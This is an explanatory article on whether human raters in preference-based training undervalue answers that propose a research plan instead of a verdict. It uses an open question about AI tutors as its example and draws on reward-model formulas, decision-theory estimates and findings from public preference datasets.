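# Do human raters penalize answers that offer a method instead of a verdict?

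## Method answers, verdicts, and how ratings train a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn part of their behaviour from people's ratings of their answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer then uses many thousands of these choices to train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. Raters can check which reply is right when a question has a known answer. An open problem has no established answer to check against, and the more useful reply may be a plan for finding one. If raters give such plans less credit than they deserve, developers will train models to stop offering them.

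The example throughout is an open question: does long-term daily use of AI tutors weaken pupils' ability to work unaided? According to Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026), the British government plans to roll out AI tutors for disadvantaged pupils, while researchers warn that the evidence for them is lacking.

In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) analysed 30 months of records on 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils. They estimate that taking up generative AI raised homework scores by 18% and lowered scores in monthly closed-book exams by 20% within six months. But the pupils chose whether and when to start, so the estimate assumes that users' and non-users' scores would otherwise have moved in parallel. They also chose their own tools, mostly general chatbots, and about 80% of users finished their homework so quickly and so well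 that they were probably having the AI do it. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. These figures therefore don't settle the question for a school considering a tutor built to coach.

Randomised trials remove the problem of self-selection, but their results disagree. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested a coaching tutor for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools and found small gains, similar to those from the same practice software without AI. The median pupil messaged the tutor on only a third of practice days, though, so the trial provides little evidence about daily use. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, a trial with 2,379 undergraduates, found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread), but this result may not apply to schoolchildren.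 Most trials are also short. In one meta-analysis, 31 of 44 studies lasted eight weeks or less, according to *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Walker, Fesler and colleagues, whose review *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) covers 52 papers able to test cause and effect, conclude that nobody yet knows whether learning gains last. They found evidence of gains persisting only for periods of three days to a week.

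### Six answers to one question

Suppose a head teacher puts the question to a chatbot. Six replies follow, with invented figures. The first is a verdict, an answer that states a conclusion to the question asked:

> Yes. Pupils who use an AI tutor every day for years get worse at working alone, because the tutor does the thinking they are supposed to practice. Schools should limit AI tutors to occasional use.

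A hedge is wording that weakens a stated conclusion without adding a plan. Sprinkled over the same reply, it produces a hedged verdict:

> The answer is probably yes. Pupils who use an AI tutor every day for years may get somewhat worse at working alone, because the tutor seems to do some of the thinking that practice is supposed to train. Perhaps schools should keep it to occasional use.

The chatbot could also decline to answer because the answer is not known, and offer no plan. That is an abstention:

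> The answer is not known because studies have not followed daily users of AI tutors for long enough.

Or it could hand the turn back with a clarifying question, which asks what the head teacher means or needs:

> Do you mean a tutor that coaches pupils and holds back the answers, or a general chatbot that will do the homework on request? How old are the pupils?

A method answer sets out how to investigate the question, and which findings would decide it, without stating a conclusion:

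> A trial could recruit 120 schools that do not yet use an AI tutor and randomly choose half to use one. In those schools, pupils aged 11 to 14 would practise maths with the tutor for 20 minutes every school day for two years. In the other schools, pupils would do the same exercises for the same time without it. Researchers would log use, because the trial can't measure the effect of daily use if pupils rarely open the tutor. Three months after access ends, all the pupils would take the same supervised exam without AI. If the 95% confidence interval for the difference in average scores (tutor minus no tutor) lies wholly below −0.1 standard deviations, daily use weakens unaided work enough to matter. If it lies wholly above −0.1, it does not. If it includes −0.1, the trial needs more schools to answer the question.

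The confidence interval is the range of differences that fit the data reasonably well, and a negative difference means the tutor schools did worse. The threshold of 0.1 is a choice, but it is not far above the gains of about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations that Oreopoulos and Low measured over a school year. The plan also includes a log, based on their experience.

Last comes the combined answer, which gives a provisional conclusion with its probability and also the plan that would test it:

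> There is about a 60% chance that daily use weakens pupils' unaided work enough to matter, mainly because many pupils let a chatbot do their homework. Researchers could test this by randomly choosing half of 120 schools to run the tutor daily for two years, then giving pupils at all 120 a supervised exam without AI three months after access ends. The answer would be yes if the tutor schools scored clearly more than 0.1 standard deviations below the others, and no if they clearly did better than that.

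How confidently an answer is worded is independent of whether it reaches a conclusion. People who write about model behaviour often mistakenly class everything except the plain verdict as "uncertainty". In the specimens, the hedged verdict differs from the plain one by a handful of words such as "probably" and "perhaps". If an experiment finds that people mark the hedged verdict down, it has measured a reaction to words that the method answer doesn't contain. The method answer gives firm instructions, though it could be rewritten timidly ("it might be worth considering a trial").

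An abstention seems closer to the method answer because both lack a conclusion, but it gives the head teacher nothing to act on, so a person who scores it low may simply be objecting to getting no help. The method answer can be acted on, at least by someone with 120 schools. A head teacher with only one school could fairly complain about this particular plan, but not about plans in general. After a clarifying question, the asker only has to send one more message and can then expect an answer, whereas the method answer requires two years of work that is supposed to settle the matter.

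OpenAI has made some of these distinctions in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The May 2024 version listed ten default behaviours, which *On OpenAI's Model Spec* reproduces. Asking clarifying questions and expressing uncertainty were separate items, and no item was about proposing a way to find out. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five broad values.

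Visible reasoning is easy to confuse with a method answer, because many current models write out steps before they reply. A reply might argue that practice builds skill, that a tutor that supplies the steps removes practice, that daily use removes it daily, and that pupils therefore get worse. This is a verdict with its reasoning shown, since the steps are complete and end in a conclusion. A method answer to the same question would describe steps that nobody has taken yet, and further thought could not complete them because the result depends on exams that pupils have not yet sat. A rater who likes to see reasoning may therefore like the verdict more for including it, but this would not be evidence that the rater likes plans.

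### How a choice becomes a reward

A rater is a person who scores or compares model answers. Usually, the rater reads a prompt and two answers, then marks the better answer according to the developer's written instructions. The two answers and the rater's choice form a preference pair.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the procedure, describes the scales that raters use. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". In early work on their model Claude, researchers at Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so forces a choice. Developers commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer the rater chose. A rater who admires the trial design but finds the verdict slightly more useful therefore produces the same label as a rater who considers the trial design an evasion.

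The label is also relative. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer need only be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. The same rater might rank the method answer below the verdict but above the abstention, so a low win rate for method answers means little unless we know which answers they were compared with. Developers also prefer to collect pairs from the model they are training, or from closely related models, because such data works better. If that model rarely writes method answers, few pairs will contain one, and the labels will carry almost no information about how raters judge them.

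Some tasks don't need a rater. In mathematics, a program can compare each solution with the known result and label the correct one as chosen. In *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when choosing between two poems. An open problem has a right answer, but nobody knows it yet, so in practice developers use preferences there too.

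The word grader covers anything that scores an answer: a rater, an answer key, a model judge (a language model prompted to score or compare answers) or a reward model. Developers build reward models because they cannot pay people to read every answer that a model produces during training. A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to predict which answers people will prefer. It takes a prompt and an answer as input and puts out a single number, the reward. The standard link between rewards and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

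P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers and e is a constant, about 2.718. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in rewards, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. With equal rewards, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the answer with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to both rewards leaves the probabilities the same.

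Fitting the reward model reverses this, inferring rewards from choices. *Reward Modeling*, a teaching page that follows Lambert's book, says to pick the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most likely. Training does this by minimising a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the answer the rater chose, averaged over all pairs.

Suppose raters see 200 pairs, each with a verdict and a method answer like the ones above, and choose the verdict in 140 of them. For simplicity, let every verdict have one reward and every method answer another. The verdict wins 70% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The average penalty is lowest at this difference, at 0.61. It is 0.69 with no difference and 0.73 with a difference of 2, which overestimates how often the verdict wins and so raises the penalty on the 60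 pairs where raters chose the method answer. The fitted reward model therefore scores the verdict about 0.85 higher than the method answer. Later training pushes the language model toward answers that earn more reward, which can magnify a modest gap.

The 0.85 gap does not show why raters chose as they did. According to Lambert's lecture, that one number combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste with the effects of the rater's culture and the interface. The specimen answers would therefore make poor experimental material. The method answer is nearly four times as long as the verdict, and length is a known bias in preference data. Another is prefix bias, in which the opening words of an answer have an outsized effect on the choice. The verdict opens with "Yes" and the method answer with "Recruit 120 schools", so the first line alone could account for a gap of 0.85.

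### When a low score is an error

The question is whether raters score an answer lower than it deserves because it offers a method instead of a verdict, when content quality, length and tone are equal.

An experimenter can keep length and tone fairly equal by padding, trimming and rewriting, but quality is harder to match because a good plan and a good conclusion are good in different ways. One solution is to start with the combined answer and remove parts of it. Replacing the 60% and the reason for it with neutral text of the same length produces a method answer with the same plan, word for word. Removing the plan instead leaves a conclusion with a probability. If raters score the combined answer lower without its conclusion but are indifferent to losing the plan, they want a conclusion and don't object to plans. If they prefer the answer without the plan, the plan itself puts them off.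 Simply comparing a verdict with a method answer cannot separate these two reactions, which call for different remedies. In the first case, a model could keep its plans and add a probability.

Even a clean result of this kind would show only what raters like. Showing that they rate plans below their worth requires a second measurement. An answer's worth depends on the decision the asker faces and on how much time, money or effort it takes to find out. Suppose the askers in the 200 pairs could choose again after acting on the answers, with full knowledge of how things turned out. If they pick the verdict in 120 pairs, the deserved gap is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. The raters' gap of 0.85 then overstates the verdict's lead by 0.44, which is the amount by which they undervalue the plans. If the askers pick the verdict in 140 pairs, the raters were right, however much they disliked the plans. If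 the askers pick it in 160, the raters overvalued the plans, even though they voted against them most of the time.

Research on teaching shows that students do not always learn more from the help they prefer. Walker and colleagues describe several studies in which students enjoyed working with an AI tool more, or found the work easier, but learned no more than the others. They also report an experiment by Cao and colleagues with 199 American college students. Those who got the correct answer and an explanation at once scored higher on a later test than those whose chatbot began with encouragement and hints. The result does not apply to open problems, because the tasks had known answers and the chatbot offered hints rather than a research plan. It is still a reason not to assume that a reply is better because it makes the asker do more of the work.

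No published study appears to have used preference data to compare plans with verdicts on open problems, and outsiders would struggle to run one on the data companies use to train their models. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Companies also usually keep their instructions to raters private. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, are a rare exception. So for most models, outsiders can't tell whether a rater who voted against a trial design disliked it or was following instructions.

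## When a method is worth more than a verdict

A rater cannot wait two years for a trial to finish before scoring the plan for it. To call a rating too low, we therefore have to estimate in advance how much each answer is worth to the asker. Five quantities are enough for a rough estimate. The verdict is right with probability p. Following the plan leads to the right conclusion with probability q, and c is the combined burden of the money, effort and delay it involves. The asker gains G by acting on a right conclusion and loses L by acting on a wrong one.

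On average, acting on the verdict is worth

pG − (1 − p)L

and following the plan is worth

qG − (1 − q)L − c

Subtracting the verdict's value from the plan's leaves (q − p)G + (q − p)L − c, so the plan is worth more when

(q − p)(G + L) > c

An asker who replaces a wrong conclusion with a right one gets the gain from being right and avoids the loss from being wrong, so the benefit is the sum of the two.

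Suppose G and L are both 1. If the verdict has a 30% chance of being right and the plan has a 70% chance of leading to the right answer, the plan is worth more as long as its cost is below 0.8. If the chances are 90% and 95%, its cost must be below 0.1. A verdict that is 90% likely to be right leaves little room for improvement, since even a perfect plan could add only 0.2.

A verdict with a 30% chance of being right makes most sense on a question with several possible answers, such as which of five teaching methods works best. On a yes-or-no question, an asker who knew the verdict had a 70% chance of being wrong could believe the opposite and be right as often as someone who followed the plan. The plan is then better only for askers who don't know how unreliable the verdict is.

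The formula holds only if the asker cares about the average outcome, all errors are equally bad, and delay matters only through c. It also requires the asker to act on the answer, which is doubtful for a plan that needs 120 schools. If the head teacher never runs the trial, q no longer matters, and the school ends up with whatever the head teacher would have guessed without the answer.

Counting only one asker, however, understates the value of research. If a verdict is 60% likely to be right, a trial is 85% likely to find the truth, and G and L are both 1, the trial is worth 0.5 more than the verdict to each school that uses its result. If the trial costs 100, no single school should pay for it, but it is worth running if more than 200 schools will use the result. So the verdict may be the better answer for a head teacher, while a plan for the trial may be the better answer for a ministry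 about to roll out tutors nationally. A rater who sees only the question may not know which of them is asking.

### The value of information

In decision theory, the value of information is the most a decision-maker should pay to learn something before choosing. The left-hand side of the inequality is a simple version of this value, and the fuller version starts from the actions available to the asker.

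Suppose the head teacher can offer the tutor daily or keep it to occasional use. Occasional use is worth 0 whatever the truth is, while daily use is worth 1 if it is harmless and −1 if it weakens unaided work. The combined answer in the previous section put the chance of harm at 60%, so daily use is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, and the head teacher should choose occasional use and get 0. A trial that was certain to reveal the truth would have a 40% chance of showing that daily use is harmless, in which case the school would gain 1. Certainty is therefore worth 0.4 to this school, and no plan for finding out the truth can be worth more.

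Real trials are sometimes wrong. A trial that gives the right result 85% of the time would have a 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34 chance of correctly clearing daily use and a 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 chance of wrongly clearing it. Its value is the difference, 0.25, which is half of what the same probabilities gave above because a right choice here leaves the school only 1 better off than a wrong one, instead of 2.

If the chance of harm were instead 95%, it would still be about 77% after a trial that cleared daily use. The head teacher would stick to occasional use whatever the result, so the trial would be worth nothing to the school, however well designed it was. A rater judging a method answer can therefore check whether any result the plan could produce would change what the asker does.

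### Giving both

A good answer that combines a verdict with a method usually beats either alone, because readers need p to judge whether a plan is worth carrying out, and the combined answer gives it. A head teacher who reads "60%" can decide whether to run a trial. The school can act on the provisional conclusion during the two years the trial takes, and it still has that conclusion if the trial never happens.

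This advantage depends on the chatbot giving an honest probability. Suppose the verdict has a 60% chance of being right but the chatbot makes up a figure of 90%, and suppose the plan has a 95% chance of success and costs 0.3. With G and L at 1, the plan seems to add only 0.1, which is less than its cost, so the asker skips it. It would actually have added 0.7, or 0.4 after costs. An asker who was ready to follow the plan would have done better with the method answer alone.

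An answer that gives a verdict and then a method also loses its advantage when the asker reads only the first sentence, because they see only the verdict. If the method was the more valuable part, it would have been better to give the method alone.

### Accuracy and informativeness

The standard so far rewards answers for being right, but an answer can become more likely to be right by claiming less. "The effects of AI tutors vary from pupil to pupil" is almost certainly true, and no school could use it. Yaniv and Foster's *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* describes this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, since a coarse estimate is more likely than a fine one to contain the truth but conveys less. An estimate that daily tutoring changes exam scores by between −2 and +2 standard deviations is very likely to be right. A school could plan around an estimate that tutoring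 lowers scores by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but that estimate could easily be wrong.

A rater who marks down the safe estimate may therefore be judging well. In a later paper, Yaniv and Foster (1997) argue that the standard for estimates should take account of the people who use them to make decisions, not just whether ranges contain the truth as often as their makers expect. In a post on overconfidence, Mandelkern and a co-author defend narrow guesses on similar grounds. A person who guesses that "Trump" will win the Republican nomination is less likely to be right than one who guesses "Trump or DeSantis", but tells the listener more. The narrower guess need not be a sign of overconfidence.

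People who give answers also feel pressure to be informative. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let respondents choose how precise to make their answers. Respondents who knew little could not be both confident and informative, and they often gave answers too precise for their confidence. A "don't know" option let them avoid this conflict.

These researchers studied estimates and guesses, not plans, but their trade-off still helps separate good method answers from bad ones. A method answer cannot be wrong about whether tutors do harm. One that offers only "more long-term research is needed" is as safe and empty as the remark that effects vary, and it deserves the same low score. The trial design in the previous section makes specific commitments, such as its threshold for harm, that a critic could attack and a school or ministry could act on. A rater who has learned to distrust vague answers has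 no reason to mark this one down for vagueness.

### The case for preferring verdicts

Still, raters have reasons to be suspicious of plans. A chatbot can write a trial design in seconds, but someone has to recruit the schools to run it. The rater has to guess q from the text, and a plan can meet every grading criterion and still be useless. Plans are also hard to prove wrong. One good study can refute a verdict, but if a plan produces nothing useful, its defenders can blame the sample, the schools or the budget. If most of the plans raters see are padding, they can reasonably discount the next one unless it contains details that a lazy writer would not have worked out.

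A plan can also hide missing work. Perhaps an hour spent studying the existing trials would have raised the chance of a correct verdict from 60% to 75%. A chatbot that skips this and proposes a new trial asks schools to pay for work it could have done itself. The problem is more serious in mathematics, because a model may be able to do the whole investigation by reasoning. AI systems settled several famous open problems this way in 2026.

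In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In the best arrangement he found, based on a square grid, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n, and he conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a general-purpose model it was testing on a collection of Erdős's problems had disproved the conjecture. The model found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n raised to a fixed power greater than 1, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that the power can be 1.014.

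A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture followed two months later. The conjecture holds that if a map built from polynomials is reversible close to every point, it is reversible as a whole. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao writes out a three-dimensional map, found with Anthropic's model Fable, for which this fails. The map sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody can work back from there to a single starting point. A brief calculation is enough to check this. Tao writes that finding the map by brute force looks highly unlikely, because 1,329 coefficients have to cancel out and a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 to adjust. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the example with a computer proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

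In both cases a research plan, however sensible, would have given the asker much less than the model delivered. But these verdicts came with proofs. Once people have checked a proof, p is practically 1, and a plan that takes any effort to carry out cannot beat it on this formula. The bare sentence "Erdős's conjecture is false" would have been just as correct but worth far less, since most experts believed the opposite and would have had no reason to change their minds.

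The famous successes are also weak evidence of how often a model could have solved the problem it was given. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, Daniel Litt observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. A rater who sees one plan for one problem usually can't tell whether the model could have solved it. The model could not have solved the tutor question, because only new exam results can settle it.

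The unit distance problem also shows why a plan can be valuable. Thomas Bloom thinks that most of the human effort on it probably went into proving the conjecture, because Erdős consistently believed it, and that plan could never have succeeded. Timothy Gowers asks how few hints an expert would have needed to find the disproof. His first hint is to look for a counterexample, and his second is to generalise the best known construction. Sawin suggested another, about which number systems to try. Gowers suspects that the complete list would be fairly short. A method answer of a few lines could therefore have been very valuable at any time in recent decades, but expert raters might well have scored it low. Gowers had thought a little about the problem himself, and it had never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture.

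Erdős's belief had much the same effect here as a misleading provisional conclusion in a combined answer. People who think they know how an investigation will end may investigate the wrong thing. The formula omits this drawback of combined answers unless q already accounts for it.

### What the asker learns on the way

The formula also leaves out anything that the asker learns besides the conclusion. In September, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false statements could harm the field. They often give students problems mainly to develop their skills. If U stands for the value of what the asker learns by investigating, the plan is worth more when

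(q − p)(G + L) + U > c

If U is large enough, a plan can be worth following even when the verdict is certain to be right and the plan would only confirm it.

Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, gives a practical reason to count U. People who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know, so even if they collect answers, they may go on to ask the wrong questions.

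Gowers declined to sign the declaration. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he describes a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems to those who mainly want to understand, and he does not think either attitude is wrong. His own example still supports counting U. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and failed, but in trying he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers. That discovery helped him understand the topic much better when he later studied it.

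Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objects that understanding can also come after the answer. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts, he writes that it may take many mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces, as already happens with long human proofs. The unit distance result gives him some support. Bloom asks whether it taught mathematicians anything new about the problem and answers "a moderated yes", because number theory is more useful for such questions than they suspected, though the disproof produced no powerful new geometric tools.

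Part of the medallists' complaint is that solutions often arrive in a rush, without a proper write-up. A verdict with a careful explanation would partly address that, and the medallists were not comparing plans with verdicts. U also varies with the asker, and may be most of the value for a doctoral student but close to nothing for a head teacher who has to set next year's timetable. If the chatbot or a research team carries out the plan, the asker may learn little more than the result.

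## What preference datasets show about direct and non-committal answers

Several large preference datasets are public, so researchers can check which kinds of answer won. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) analysed seven of these datasets without choosing in advance which answer features to look for. They estimated the effects of several features related to method answers, including hedges, refusals, clarifying questions and practical steps. They found nothing about method answers themselves, and their account of what a dataset can measure helps explain why.

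### What a dataset can measure

In their terms, a measurable preference is a way the two answers in a pair differ. An expressed preference is a difference that also predicts which answer the rater chose. If no pair contains an answer that offers a method, the labels cannot show what raters think of such answers.

Raters can only compare the answers they are shown, so the way a dataset's answers are generated limits which preferences it can reveal. PRISM and Community Alignment, two of the seven datasets, both asked raters to start conversations about values. PRISM used answers from 21 models, and those answers differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question at all. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with diverse values, and these differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. To learn what raters think of research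 plans, researchers would have to ask models to write them.

Movva and colleagues find the features in a dataset in two steps. First, they convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's list from the other's. Then they train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild these differences from a limited set of features. It has 32 features for each dataset and uses about four of them for each pair of answers. A feature's value is positive if the first answer shows more of it, negative if the second does, and zero if the network doesn't use it for that pair.

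The second step is to describe the features, which so far are only numbers. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of how the answers differ, such as in their use of emojis. Another model then reads 300 other pairs and judges which answer fits the description better. If its judgments do not correlate with the feature's values, the researchers discard the feature.

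Neither step uses the raters' choices, so a developer could run both before hiring any raters and find out whether any of the comparisons are between a plan and a verdict.

A third step brings in the choices. For each feature, the researchers fit a regression:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βD + γℓ)

σ is the logistic function, as in Bradley and Terry's formula. D is 1 if answer A shows the feature and 0 if answer B does, and ℓ is the difference in word count. The regression estimates α, β and γ from the choices. Including ℓ keeps a feature from looking popular merely because long answers tend to have it. The win-rate change is A's predicted chance of winning when A has the feature minus its chance when B has it, at the same difference in length, averaged over the comparisons.

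Because the researchers also shuffle the order of the answers, the two win rates are about equally far from 50%. A win-rate change of −14 percentage points means that the answer with the feature wins about 43% of the time and the other wins 57%. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this to a reward gap of ln(0.57/0.43), or about 0.28.

Across the seven datasets, 160 features passed the second step, and none describes an answer that proposes a way to find something out. The datasets could still contain a small number of such answers, because an autoencoder with only 32 features captures mainly common differences, and the rarest feature it found occurs in about 1% of pairs. Raters' views of method answers therefore have to be inferred from their views of the most similar answers that the features do describe.

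### Direct answers and evasive ones

The datasets come from very different settings. HH-RLHF contains conversations from Anthropic's early work on helpful and harmless assistants. Arena is a public website where visitors put a request to two unnamed models and vote for one of the replies. PRISM's raters talked to models about contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. The Reddit dataset consists of comments written by people, and a comment counts as preferred if it has at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as its rival. PKU-SafeRLHF is about safety. The features closest to the question are these, with win-rate changes in percentage points:

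| Dataset | What the answer does | Win-rate change | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice, with no clarifying question | +7 | 24% |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Arena | Uses cautious, non-committal framing | −21 | 22% |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 | 12% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
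| PRISM | Asserts a definitive opinion | −8 | 23% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives a definitive answer, with no hedging or refusal | +9 | 12% |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's circumstances | +1 (not significant) | 12% |
| Community Alignment | Offers actionable steps over advice about mindset | +17 | 15% |

The largest number in the table, for refusals in Arena, has the least to do with open problems. Movva and colleagues read the Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that one model correctly refused a toxic request while the other often wrote the sexual or harmful content. Visitors nearly always voted against the refusal. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, answers that engaged with violent or illegal requests did 14 points worse.

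According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), refusal does little to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. In any case, abstaining because nobody knows the answer is different from refusing to write harmful content.

The results for uncertainty are more relevant and mostly consistent. Uncertain or non-committal answers lost votes in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Arena, while definitive ones gained votes on Reddit and in PKU-SafeRLHF. This consistency is notable because these groups of raters disagree about much else. For example, flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF.

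However, the descriptions combine several kinds of answer. "Expresses uncertainty or deflects" covers replies that include "probably", state that nobody knows, or change the subject. The PKU-SafeRLHF features separate these a little. Definitive answers gained 9 points in that dataset over ones that hedged or refused, but a separate feature for using tentative wording instead of direct statements had a win-rate change of +3. Fewer than half of the dataset's features have a statistically significant effect, so the +3 may be noise. Still, if tentative wording alone lost many votes, the change should have been clearly negative. Experiments that vary only the wording are a better test.

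PRISM's raters marked down definitive opinions, but marked down refusals to give any opinion more heavily. Movva and colleagues conclude that these raters want a model to respond, with the right amount of balance. In Community Alignment, answers that depended on the person's circumstances did about as well as definitive recommendations. For example, one answer about how well a job applicant needs to speak a language gave an intermediate level for most positions and a higher one for senior or research roles. The rater who chose it complained that a rival answer was "too strict".

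This is the most encouraging result for method answers, since a conditional answer also withholds a single conclusion and says what it depends on. A method answer also explains how to find out which condition holds, but it leaves the asker with more to do. The language applicant already knew which job they wanted, but the head teacher does not know how pupils will do in an exam two years from now.

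### Do raters like concrete steps?

Perhaps raters dislike evasion but like being told what to do. If so, they should clearly prefer a well-made trial design to an abstention, and might rate it about as highly as a verdict.

In Community Alignment, answers with concrete, practical suggestions gained 36 points over replies that turned the request into an ethical, philosophical or systemic question. Answers that offered cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details lost 25 points. Answers that recommended gradual preparation before acting gained 13 points, although they asked people to wait. In HH-RLHF, answers with specific details, such as targeted questions, concrete suggestions and resources, had a win-rate change of +6.

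This effect disappears elsewhere, with concrete, actionable advice showing a win-rate change of 0 on Reddit and −1 in PRISM. Reddit users favoured anecdotes and encouragement over concrete guidance by 10 points, and PRISM's raters favoured generic emotional support over actionable advice by 7. So raters disliked evasion in five datasets but strongly preferred steps in only one, where the alternative was often abstract advice about mindset.

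The steps in these datasets also differ from those in a research plan. One Community Alignment rater praised an answer about learning to sketch because it started with very basic shapes and then gave the next steps. A list of steps answers a question about how to do something, but it doesn't answer the head teacher's question of whether daily use weakens pupils' work. If raters like steps in answers to how-to questions, that is therefore weak evidence that they would accept steps in place of a yes or no.

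Specific plans should at least get higher ratings than vague ones. In an example from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), most human raters preferred an answer with specific technical details to one that listed generalities.

### Questions in return

Clarifying questions also postpone the answer, and the evidence on whether raters penalize them is mixed. Direct advice beat clarifying questions by 7 points in HH-RLHF, and answers with follow-up questions had a 5-point lower win rate in PRISM. But on Reddit, comments that asked no follow-up question had a 9-point lower win rate.

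An older analysis of Arena votes suggests that it matters whether the question was necessary. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, chose 29 properties in advance, such as being funny, being polite and containing no severe errors. They sampled 5,240 pairs of answers and had GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the most advanced models, rate most of the properties in each answer from 0 to 3. For each property they recorded +1 if answer A did better, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were level. They then fitted the formula

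P(A chosen) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₉φ₂₉)

where each φ is one of these comparisons and each α is the weight that raters appear to give the property. The regression was Bayesian, which means that it started from an assumption, in this case that each weight was probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative, and revised it in light of the votes. For any property, σ(α) is the chance that an answer wins if it does better on that property and the two are otherwise equal. A value below 50% means that people dislike the property.

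Admitting limits was among the three least liked properties in nine of the eleven kinds of request, including requests for advice and for knowledge. The exceptions were exam questions and functional writing, such as emails. But Li and colleagues defined the property as admitting a mistake or an inability, as when a chatbot explains that it cannot access the internet. These votes therefore don't show how people would react to an answer that admits a limit in the evidence, such as telling the head teacher that no study of AI tutors has followed pupils for long enough.

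In the 459 pairs where the user's request was unclear, clarifying the user's intent was among the three most liked properties, and admitting limits was again among the three least liked. But asking for more information or raising follow-up questions was among the three least liked in four of the eleven kinds of request, including coding and creative writing. People seem to accept a question when they can see why it's needed.

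In a small experiment, Li and colleagues also told GPT-4-Turbo to write answers with the three properties that people liked least for each kind of request. Two of the researchers compared these with its ordinary answers to 80 prompts, and its win rate fell from 50% to 35%. Telling it to aim for the three most liked properties made no difference. The drop suggests that the disliked properties cause people to vote against an answer, but the experiment changed three at a time, so it cannot show how much of the drop came from admitting limits.

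Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA*, asked people whether they would rather see the answers to every possible meaning of an ambiguous question, or answer a clarifying question about which meaning they intended and then get a single answer. Three people considered each of 100 questions like "When did the £20 note come out?", which has a different answer for each series of banknotes. A majority chose the clarifying question in 59% of cases and the full list in 33%, and there was no majority in the other 8%. All three people chose the clarifying question in 23 cases and the list in five, none of which involved a question with more than three meanings.

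People in this test compared whole exchanges, so they knew that the clarifying question would lead to an answer. Raters who compare single replies do not see what comes next. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this biases raters toward complete answers that presume what the user meant. The researchers therefore based preference labels on the model's next reply, after a simulated user had answered the clarifying question. Models trained on these labels scored 4 to 5 points higher than models trained on ordinary labels on F1, which penalises both wrong and missing answers.

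This remedy would not work for method answers. The researchers in these experiments already had the correct answers, but nobody can simulate the result of the tutor trial.

### When uncertainty deserves to lose

Raters may often have been right to mark uncertainty down, because most of the prompts were everyday requests for advice, opinions and creative writing. Someone who asks for holiday ideas isn't helped by being told that it is hard to say. Movva and colleagues had removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems. This filter may also have removed open problems in mathematics, since these have correct answers too.

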